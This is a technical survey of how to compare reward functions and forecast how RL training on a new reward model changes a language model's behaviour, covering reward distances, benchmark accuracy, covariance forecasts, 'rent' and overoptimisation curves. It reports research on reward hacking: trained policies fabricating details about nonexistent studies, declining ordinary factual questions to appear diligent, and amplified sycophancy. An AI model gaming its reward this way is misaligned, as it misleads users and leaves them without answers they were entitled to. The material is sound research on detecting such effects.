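The canonicalisation step pairs up states at random, so it needs rewards for impossible moves, such as a robot jumping from one side of a room to the other. A hand-written formula may give sensible rewards for these moves, but a neural network trained only on real movements gives arbitrary ones, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*.

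Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the states in the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the robot could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$ in one step. Shaping still cancels out. The last term can pair states that aren't one step apart, but they are at least close together. The rest of the method is the same as in EPIC.

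Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a task in which the agent moves to a goal among bouncing balls, and on a simulated robot arm. On the arm task with random behaviour, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from numerical labels (0.182). The policy trained on the preference reward scored 32.8 and the one trained on the label reward scored 82.3, so EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the label reward, but this small difference gave little indication that one policy would score less than half as much as the other.

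DARD lacks EPIC's protection against changes in the environment because it compares rewards only on transitions that are possible under the current dynamics. It also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, and had modified the arm task to make nearby rewards differ more.

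### What a distance cannot tell about the learner

Designers use shaping because it helps agents learn faster, yet both distances between a shaped reward and the original are zero. In the bouncing-balls task, the true reward led to an average score of 9.6 and a shaped version led to 12.0, even though both measures put the distance between them at zero. Neither distance would help someone choose between a reward for pressing a button and a shaped reward that also guides the hand towards it.

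A reward's distance from the designer's goal is limited in how well it can predict a trained policy's score. In the grid world of Singh and colleagues, many rewards led to higher fitness than using fitness itself as the reward, although fitness is at distance zero from the designer's goal. The same effect may help explain why *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no correlation between a reward's similarity to the benchmark's own reward and the score of its policy.

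Still, comparing rewards directly helps the designer tell a wrong reward from a failure of learning, which they can't do from a rollout alone. If a candidate is very close to the trusted reward but its policy does badly, the designer knows to keep the goal and change the learning algorithm or add shaping.

The larger practical difficulty is that the designer needs a trusted reward function to compare against. The delivery firm from the earlier example judges its robots by repeat orders and has no formula for scoring each action they take. But its manager could probably watch several deliveries and say which were better.

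### Comparing how a reward and a person rank whole attempts

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score. A person compares a number of trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by their returns. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

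$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driving style that crashes one time in ten earns $0.9\times 10 - 0.1\times 50 = 4$ on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Raising the crash penalty above 90 would fix the disagreement by making parking the better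 option, and the coefficient would rise to 1.

Potential shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, the term $-\Phi(s_0)$ from the earlier sum no longer cancels.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, using a four-by-four version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better on the evaluation metric, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings.

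| Information shown | Correct choices | Mental workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Also the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. The gains in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the savings in time were not. The study's design also favored the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came directly from the evaluation metric, so it contained no human error, and the times don't include the work of producing it. The researchers also deliberately chose pairs of rewards that differed in scale or looked misleading when read one state at a time.

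A newer method, from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), uses the coefficient where even one training run is expensive, and never has the agent act in the environment. Language models first propose a few measurable features of the task. For pandemic lockdown rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The method then generates hypothetical outcomes by choosing values for these features, collects judgments about which of two outcomes is better, and fits a weight for each feature to those judgments.

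They scored the resulting rewards by the coefficient, using 500 real trajectories and a known true reward. In one test, on insulin doses for diabetes patients, the true reward put health risks first. Rewards that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of this goal had an average coefficient of 0.27. When a language model instead used the description to answer the comparisons, the coefficient was 0.85. On one of the two traffic control goals, the new method did worse than writing the reward directly.

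Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on these rewards, because training takes substantial resources in all three of their environments. Their results therefore show that the rewards rank behaviour well, but do not show how well an agent would learn from them.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

Developers of language models compare reward models in much the same way. They collect pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Published benchmarks rank many reward models by accuracy, and a team can use these rankings to choose one for training.

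It is less clear whether the rankings predict the result of training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with each of several reward models. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, then judged the results. Among the top reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, tended to produce worse language models.

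They attribute this to the benchmark pairs, many of which are very unlike the responses a reward model compares in training. A benchmark pair is often a good response and a deliberately damaged version of it, whereas the responses in training come from a single language model and may be very similar. Frick and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from 16,038 votes by real users and 2,555 questions with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same model. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, the most accurate reward model picked the correct one only 69% of the time.

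The 32 responses also allow a test closer to optimisation. The reward model picks the response it scores highest from a set of 1, then 2, and so on up to 32, and the researchers check how often the pick is correct. A larger set is more likely to include a correct response, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates. On a set of coding problems, many reward models showed this kind of over-optimisation.

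*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a benchmark score can predict performance well or poorly, depending on how the reward model is used. The researchers made the benchmark harder by having reward models pick the best of four responses and by using mostly unpublished questions from real users. They first tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses (16 here) and the reward model selects one. The average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance across seven other tests, so it predicts best-of-N performance well without any training.

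They also used PPO to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 of the reward models. The benchmark roughly identified the weak reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. Reward models usually start as copies of a language model, and Malik and colleagues found that the main problem was starting from a model outside the policy's own line. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tulu 3 policy, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model. Training also went worse when the prompts used for the reward model didn't match those used for the policy. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward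 model itself.

### Why an accurate reward model can lead to slow learning

A reward model's accuracy measures only how often it scores the better response higher, not by how much. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of the difference affects how fast training can go.

Suppose a policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D, equally often, and their true quality falls in that order. One reward model scores them 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. It orders every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Another scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. It orders C and D incorrectly, so its accuracy is 83%. But training on the first model's scores would push the policy only weakly from D toward A, while training on the second's would push it strongly away from both C and D.

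The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy actually produces. It is 0.0005 for the first reward model and 0.125 for the second, or 250 times as large. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

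This applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Cutting the variance by a factor of 250 makes this minimum about 6.3 times as long, because low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training.

Multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1 would raise the variance, so researchers normally put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help a reward model whose large score differences all involve responses the policy rarely writes.

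A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that leads to arbitrarily slow progress and a much less accurate one that does far better. With $n$ possible responses, the accuracy of the second can be as low as $2/n$, which is the accuracy of a reward model that ranks the best response first and all the others in reverse order. The proof assumes a policy far simpler than a real language model, in which each response has its own adjustable probability. However, Razin and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a reward model with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

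The variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. The same reward model can give one language model's responses clearly different scores and another's nearly identical ones, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. A forecast has to use samples from the model the team plans to train.

### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

Accuracy, correlation and average error all summarise a reward over a dataset. Training then changes the policy, and the new policy may concentrate on cases that were rare in that dataset.

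For a language model that gives one response per prompt, a short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and $\epsilon$ the average size of the error $|\hat r - r|$ on the data. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best policy for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat r$. The regret of $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[r-\hat r] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r]$$

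The middle term is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. If neither policy produces any response more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the data, each of the other two terms is at most $K\epsilon$, so the regret is at most $2K\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ gives a useful guarantee only if $K$ is also small, and optimisation tends to make $K$ large.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 responses in the data are worth 0.9, and the learned reward gives them exactly that score. The remaining response uses a trick that is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. The average error is only 0.001, and the learned reward compares 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Yet the policy that maximises it uses the trick every time and has a regret of 0.9. $K$ is 1,000, so the bound is 2, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

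The average error alone could rule out this outcome only if it were below 0.0009. If the trick appeared once in a million responses, this threshold would be a thousand times lower. A reward model can therefore do almost perfectly on a test set and still lead to a terrible policy.

A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The closed-form solution multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, since the trick scores 0.1 more than the other responses. With the same reward model, and therefore the same test accuracy, the ideal policy uses the trick only 0.3% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$ but 96% of the time when $\beta = 0.01$.

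## Forecasting the change in behaviour from samples of the current model

According to the last of the five views, developers can forecast how a language model will respond to a new reward from a sample of its current answers. They score each answer with the old and new reward models and see which kinds of answer score higher under the new one and which score lower. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so features common among the answers whose scores rise should become more common. Unlike PoEM, this method does not need a library of trained experts. It also does not need a general measure of how far apart two rewards are, because it compares the rewards only on answers that this particular model writes.

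Developers often edit reward models, and an edit can have side effects that a fixed test set doesn't reveal. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and it got more trivia questions wrong. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish an edit that removes a bias from one that swaps it for another, even if the scorer knows the true reward. They recommend measuring how several features shift when a policy is optimised for the edited reward.

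OpenAI found a side effect of this kind only after releasing the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because a reward signal for a "Nerdy" writing style accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI later removed the signal, but according to its *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Scoring a sample of answers with and without the signal might have revealed the preference earlier, but someone would have had to think of checking for mentions of creatures.

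### Why a feature moves with its covariance

Let $f(y)$ be a feature of a response $y$. It can be a count, such as the number of headers, or a yes-or-no property, such as whether the response ends with a summary. An idealised training step multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta r}\mid x\big]} \approx \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\big[1+\eta\,(r(x,y)-\bar r_x)\big]$$

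Here $\eta$ is the effective learning rate and $\bar r_x$ is the average reward of the responses to prompt $x$. The approximation holds when $\eta r$ is small. Multiplying by $f$ and summing over the responses gives the change in the feature's average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f]-\mathbb{E}_t[f] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_t[f r]-\mathbb{E}_t[f]\,\bar r_x\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,r)$$

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to have higher rewards. A step on the new reward changes the feature by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,r_{\text{new}})$ and a step on the old one by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,r_{\text{old}})$. The edit makes a difference of $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)$ per step, where $\Delta r = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$. Over the first $T$ steps, while the covariance stays roughly the same, this adds up to about $\eta T\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)$.

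Training may instead continue until the KL penalty stops it. By the closed-form solution, the ideal policy for the new reward is the ideal policy for the old one with each response reweighted by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. This has the same form as the single step, with $1/\beta$ in place of $\eta$, so the same approximation applies. Wang and colleagues combine the two cases in one rule:

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big], \qquad \kappa = \begin{cases}\eta T & \text{early in training}\\ 1/\beta & \text{at equilibrium}\end{cases}$$

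where $\Delta s$ is the difference that the edit makes to the feature's average. The covariance has to be calculated within each prompt because the responses to a prompt compete only with one another. If the new reward model gives every essay an extra point, essays are long and the pooled data show a link between length and reward, but no essay gains on any other answer to the same prompt.

For a yes-or-no feature that a share $q$ of the responses have, the covariance equals $q(1-q)$ times the difference in average $\Delta r$ between responses with the feature and those without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) similarly shows that, to first order, whether training makes a model agree with its users more often depends on a gap in average reward. Because of the factor $q(1-q)$, the share of responses with a rare feature changes slowly. In the experiments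 by Wang and colleagues, 39% of responses ended with a summary and 3% contained a list of resources, so the same gap in reward would change the share with summaries about eight times as much as the share with resource lists. If no sampled response has the feature, the forecast change is zero.

An exact version of the rule, which evolutionary biologists call the Price equation, replaces $\eta r$ with the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested it on a small model that answered arithmetic questions with four options and a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint as well. The sum of the covariances over the training steps came within 0.033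 of the actual change in how often wrong hints swayed the answers. But calculating the ratios requires the updated model, so anyone making a forecast has to guess them from the rewards, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt equally often. (The figures are invented.)

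| Answer | Length in tokens | Old score | New score | Change in score | Length minus average | Change minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −150 | −0.3 | 45 |
| B | 200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 300 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | +50 | −0.1 | −5 |
| D | 400 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +150 | +0.4 | 60 |

The products add up to 100, and dividing by four gives a covariance of 25. Length has a covariance of −5 with the old scores and 20 with the new ones, so the edit turns a slight preference for short answers into a stronger preference for long ones.

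If the effective learning rate is 0.01, then $\kappa$ is 0.5 after 50 steps, and answers should be 12.5 tokens longer than after 50 more steps on the old reward. Now suppose the model is already at its ideal policy for the old reward, with $\beta = 0.5$. At equilibrium $\kappa$ is 2, and the average length should rise by 50 tokens, from 250 to 300. Exact reweighting of the four answers gives 303 tokens.

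With $\beta = 0.1$, the rule predicts an average of 500 tokens, which is longer than any of the four answers. Exact reweighting gives 395 tokens. The rule is a straight-line approximation, so it predicts the direction of a change more reliably than the size of a large one. *CriticHack* (2026) applies exact reweighting to 512 recorded robot attempts to predict how success rates will change. Even exact reweighting can only shift probability among things the robot already does.

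### Planting new prices in a reward model

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues changed how much a reward model rewards four features and checked whether the trained policies changed accordingly. They define the reward for a feature as the average drop in a response's score when a program deletes the feature and keeps every other character. The four features were headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources.

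A reward model learns from pairs of responses, each labelled with the probability that the first response is better. For each feature, the researchers made about 600 pairs of a response with the feature and a copy without it. To raise the reward for the feature, they increased the label. For example, if the original reward model scored the two versions equally, the label was 50%, and adding 4 points to the raw score for the feature raised the label to 98%.

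They also trained a placebo model, whose labels all came from the original reward model's scores. The placebo and the edited models saw the same 5,997 pairs in the same order and differed only in the labels, so comparing an edited model with the placebo separates the effect of the new reward weights from the effect of retraining. The eight edited models covered half of the sixteen possible combinations of high and low weights for the four features.

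The policies were copies of Qwen3-1.7B. Six starting policies had been trained with different random seeds for 600 steps of RLOO on the original reward model, then for 50 steps on the placebo. From each one, Wang and colleagues ran nine training runs of 200 steps, one on the placebo and one on each of the eight edited models, for a total of 54 runs.

Before the first of these runs, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from every starting policy on 200 prompts, scored them with all the reward models, and fixed the forecasts and the analysis plan. Each set of forecasts used 3,200 responses, about 3% of the number a single run generates.

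They compared the covariance forecast with a second forecast that uses only the reward each feature adds. The second forecast multiplies the change in each feature's reward by that feature's covariance with the other features. If headers earn more reward, it predicts more headers and more of whatever usually accompanies them. The two forecasts would agree if a reward model's score were the sum of the rewards for each feature. But on responses with both kinds of formatting, deleting the headers and bold text lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations, deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

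### How well the forecasts did

Two of the edited models raised the reward for summaries and lowered the reward for headers. Response length grew out of control under both, with 48% of responses hitting the length limit under one and 30% under the other, so a rule in the plan excluded them from the main analysis. The other six models and four features gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 changes went in the predicted direction.

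The price forecast also got these 20 directions right, so the two forecasts differ in the sizes of the changes they predicted. The table gives the share of the change by steps 160 to 200 that each forecast explained for the plan's three primary features.

| Feature | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
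| All three | 82% | 50% |

Length accounts for most of the gap between the two forecasts. Nobody can delete a response's length and keep the rest, so deletion can't measure length's own effect on the score. When a reward model starts to reward headers more, the longer responses that contain headers may also score higher. The covariance forecast includes this effect because it uses the change in the whole score. For length, the deletion-based forecast even had the wrong sign under two of the six models. The gap remained when the two runaway models were included. Across all eight, the covariance forecast explained 83% and the deletion-based forecast 15%.

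The 82% measures relative sizes. Wang and colleagues fitted $\kappa$ to the results after the runs, separately for each feature, although a single value for all three explained just as much. In a stricter test, they used real upgrades, replacing the original reward model, trained on 3,000 preference pairs, with each of three better-trained ones. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. They kept the values of $\kappa$ from the earlier runs and fixed the forecasts in advance.

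Across three starting policies, the forecasts got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change. Formatting and length rose under all three upgrades, as predicted. The largest miss was under the Llama upgrade, where the policy added about three and a half times as many headers as forecast. For GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within each prompt, the method applied the same adjustment to the scores, then correctly predicted all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the change.

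The fitted values of $\kappa$ were between 41 and 49, while $1/\beta$ was 200. To see why, Wang and colleagues raised the reward for headers and lists and trained for 400 steps at three values of $\beta$. At first, formatting increased at about the same rate at all three, as expected if the learning rate and the number of steps determine $\kappa$. Later it levelled off, which fits the KL penalty, but too soon. The long-run increase was 7.4 elements per response at $\beta = 0.0025$ and 3.9 at $\beta = 0.01$, although $1/\beta$ implies a fourfold difference.

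They suggest that training also pulls the policy towards its starting point, as if $\beta$ were larger by about 0.003 to 0.007. This adjustment fitted the results for price rises but not those of a later test with price cuts. A team that wants to forecast the size of a change in behaviour therefore has to estimate $\kappa$ from an earlier edit in its own training setup.

### Forecasting rent

More headers may be good or bad for users, so a designer also needs a forecast of quality. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the rent of a response as its proxy reward minus its gold reward. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model used in training, and the gold reward is the average score from two larger reward models, with all scores on a common scale. In the paper's experiments, between 41% and 66% of the increase in proxy reward was rent.

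How a policy earned rent depended on its reward model. Policies trained on a Qwen reward model invented details when answering at least 97% of questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. A Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy. Instead, they typically explained how to look up the answer.

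Rent is a number attached to each response, so it can replace $f$ in the rule. The forecast is then $\kappa$ times the covariance between rent and $\Delta r$. This covers tricks that nobody has listed as features, as long as they appear in the sample and the gold reward detects them. In the planted-price experiment, the ranking of the six edited models by forecast rent had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200.

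| Price of headers | Price of lists | Price of summaries | Forecast (covariance) | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Up | 0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| Up | Down | Down | 0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| Up | Up | Up | 0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Up | Up | Down | 0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| Down | Down | Down | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 |
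| Down | Up | Down | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 |

A designer who chose the edit with the lowest forecast rent would have picked the one in the last row, which ended with the highest rent. Training each candidate for 30 steps and comparing the results would have led to the same mistake. The proxy reward hardly changed in the late phase, so nearly all the extra rent came from a fall in gold reward. The forecasts of headers, lists and length remained accurate.

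The reversal recurred when Wang and colleagues equalised the spread of the edited reward models' scores and repeated the experiment with three starting policies. The spread had differed between models, and under RLOO a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate. In the repeat, the correlation was 1.00 early and −0.60 late. With GRPO it went from 0.89 to −0.83.

As forecast, rent fell under all three real upgrades, most with the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs and least with the Llama model, both early and at step 200. This is a small test, since a random guess would order three upgrades correctly one time in six. The forecasts for the upgrades were also much larger, from −0.033 to −0.065, than those for the planted edits, none of which exceeded 0.009 in either direction. When first effects are that small, a little later drift can overturn a ranking.

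Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to 13 changes of reward from their previous paper, including length penalties and audits, which replace the proxy reward with the gold reward for some responses. The forecasts ranked the changes in rent almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100, but the researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed this test. The correlation for gold reward was only 0.40. Gold reward matters more to a designer who wants better answers, because rent can fall without any gain in quality. In the previous paper, rare but severe audits halved the share of proxy gain that was rent, yet independent judges preferred the resulting answers barely more often than answers from training without audits.

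### Why the ranking may have reversed

The rule uses the covariance at the start of training, but the covariance changes as the policy changes. In an exploratory analysis done after seeing the results, Wang and colleagues found that late rent tracked each policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The divergence was largest when the reward for headers fell. Those policies at first removed headers at about the predicted rate, but by step 200 they had removed two to three times as many as predicted. None of the real upgrades lowered the reward for headers, which would explain why their order held.

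The researchers tested this explanation with 27 new runs that compared a price rise with an equal price cut at three values of $\beta$. They predicted that gold reward would fall more after the cut, in line with how far the policy travelled. The policies did travel further after the cut in all nine comparisons, but gold reward fell more at only one value of $\beta$, where every response had also hit the length limit. The correlation between gold reward and distance was −0.35, which was weaker than their criterion of −0.5. The prediction about gold reward therefore failed, and the cause of the reversal is still unknown.

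In new samples from the policies at step 400 with $\beta = 0.02$, the incentive to remove formatting after its reward was lowered had doubled. With $\beta = 0.005$, it had changed sign, so the reward model with the lower reward for formatting now gave a stronger incentive to add formatting than the placebo did. Wang and colleagues don't know why, and they cannot yet forecast such changes before training.

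### A recipe for comparing two reward models

All the tests by Wang and colleagues used one policy design with 1.7 billion parameters, and the planted edits all started from one original reward model. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for much larger models or for runs of thousands of steps. It is cheap enough to try, however, and the researchers give a recipe:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, with the same settings as in training.
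2. Score every response with the current and the candidate reward model, on the scales that training will use. For GRPO, divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores for its prompt.
3. For each behaviour of interest, such as length or refusals, calculate the covariance with the change in score within each prompt, and average over the prompts.
4. Do the same for a measure of quality, such as the score from a stronger judge.
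5. Use the signs to forecast the direction of each change. To forecast sizes, fit $\kappa$ for each behaviour to the results of a past edit.
6. During training, track the KL divergence from the starting policy. At a checkpoint, take new samples and repeat the calculation, and discard the original forecast if the covariance has changed substantially.

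## Does the start of training predict the end?

Some researchers expect training to follow smooth curves, so that a designer can predict later results by fitting a curve to early ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) predicted the second half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from the first half. Others object that training changes the policy, and that the changed policy faces different incentives from those the forecast was based on. Wang and colleagues forecast a ranking of reward-model edits by rent, but the ranking had reversed by step 200. Early scores can also cause ORSO to underrate rewards that produce slow progress at first.

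A formula that Wang and colleagues derive for an idealised training run helps to locate the disagreement:

$$\Delta s(t) \approx \frac{1-e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta r)$$

This is the covariance rule again, with a single fraction replacing the separate values of $\kappa$ for early training and equilibrium. If a designer trains every candidate with the same $\eta$ and $\beta$, the fraction is the same for all of them at every step, so their order can change only if the covariance changes during training. Otherwise, a candidate that leads after ten steps stays ahead.

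### How a reward can help first and harm later

In a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious score. Suppose that only C has the spurious feature, with a score of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the closed-form solution gives the ideal policy for any KL penalty:

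| KL penalty coefficient | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.09 | 79% | 11% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

As the coefficient shrinks, the policy first replaces B with A, which raises quality, and then replaces A with C, which lowers it. Each small step changes average quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and reward, so quality peaks where that covariance reaches zero. In a sample from the reference policy, the covariance is positive and only one in fifty answers is C, so a forecast from that sample would predict steady improvement.

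### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

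They plotted it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation helps and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors offset that benefit. This $\beta$ is fitted to the results and is not the KL penalty, which was zero in most of these runs.

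To find the peaks, set the slope to zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a designer has fitted $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ to a reinforcement learning run. The gold reward peaks at $d^{*} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), where it reaches $0.4 \times 4.5 \approx 1.8$. It falls back to its starting value at $d = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$, or about 148 nats.

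A small error in $\beta$ moves the predicted peak a long way. If the designer uses 0.36 instead of 0.4, the formula predicts a peak gold reward of 2.13 at 35 nats. A policy trained to 35 nats would actually score 1.71, only about 5% below the best possible, so the error does little harm if the designer only wants to know when to stop training. But the predicted score is a quarter too high, which could easily put the wrong candidate first.

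### What the curves need before they can predict

The curves describe how a reward model fails as a policy is optimized against it, but using them requires first estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from gold rewards at several distances from the starting policy. The early points give little information about where the curve will bend. The reinforcement learning formula is also wrong close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

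A designer can't save computation by fitting the curve to best-of-N results and using its peak to predict the peak under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, and they warn against comparing methods by their KL divergence.

They did find one way to forecast results for a reward model that nobody has yet optimised against, using results from reward models of other sizes. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. A team that has tested a few sizes could therefore estimate the peak for another. This doesn't extend to a reward model with a new purpose or a new kind of training data, because the pattern only covers differences in size.

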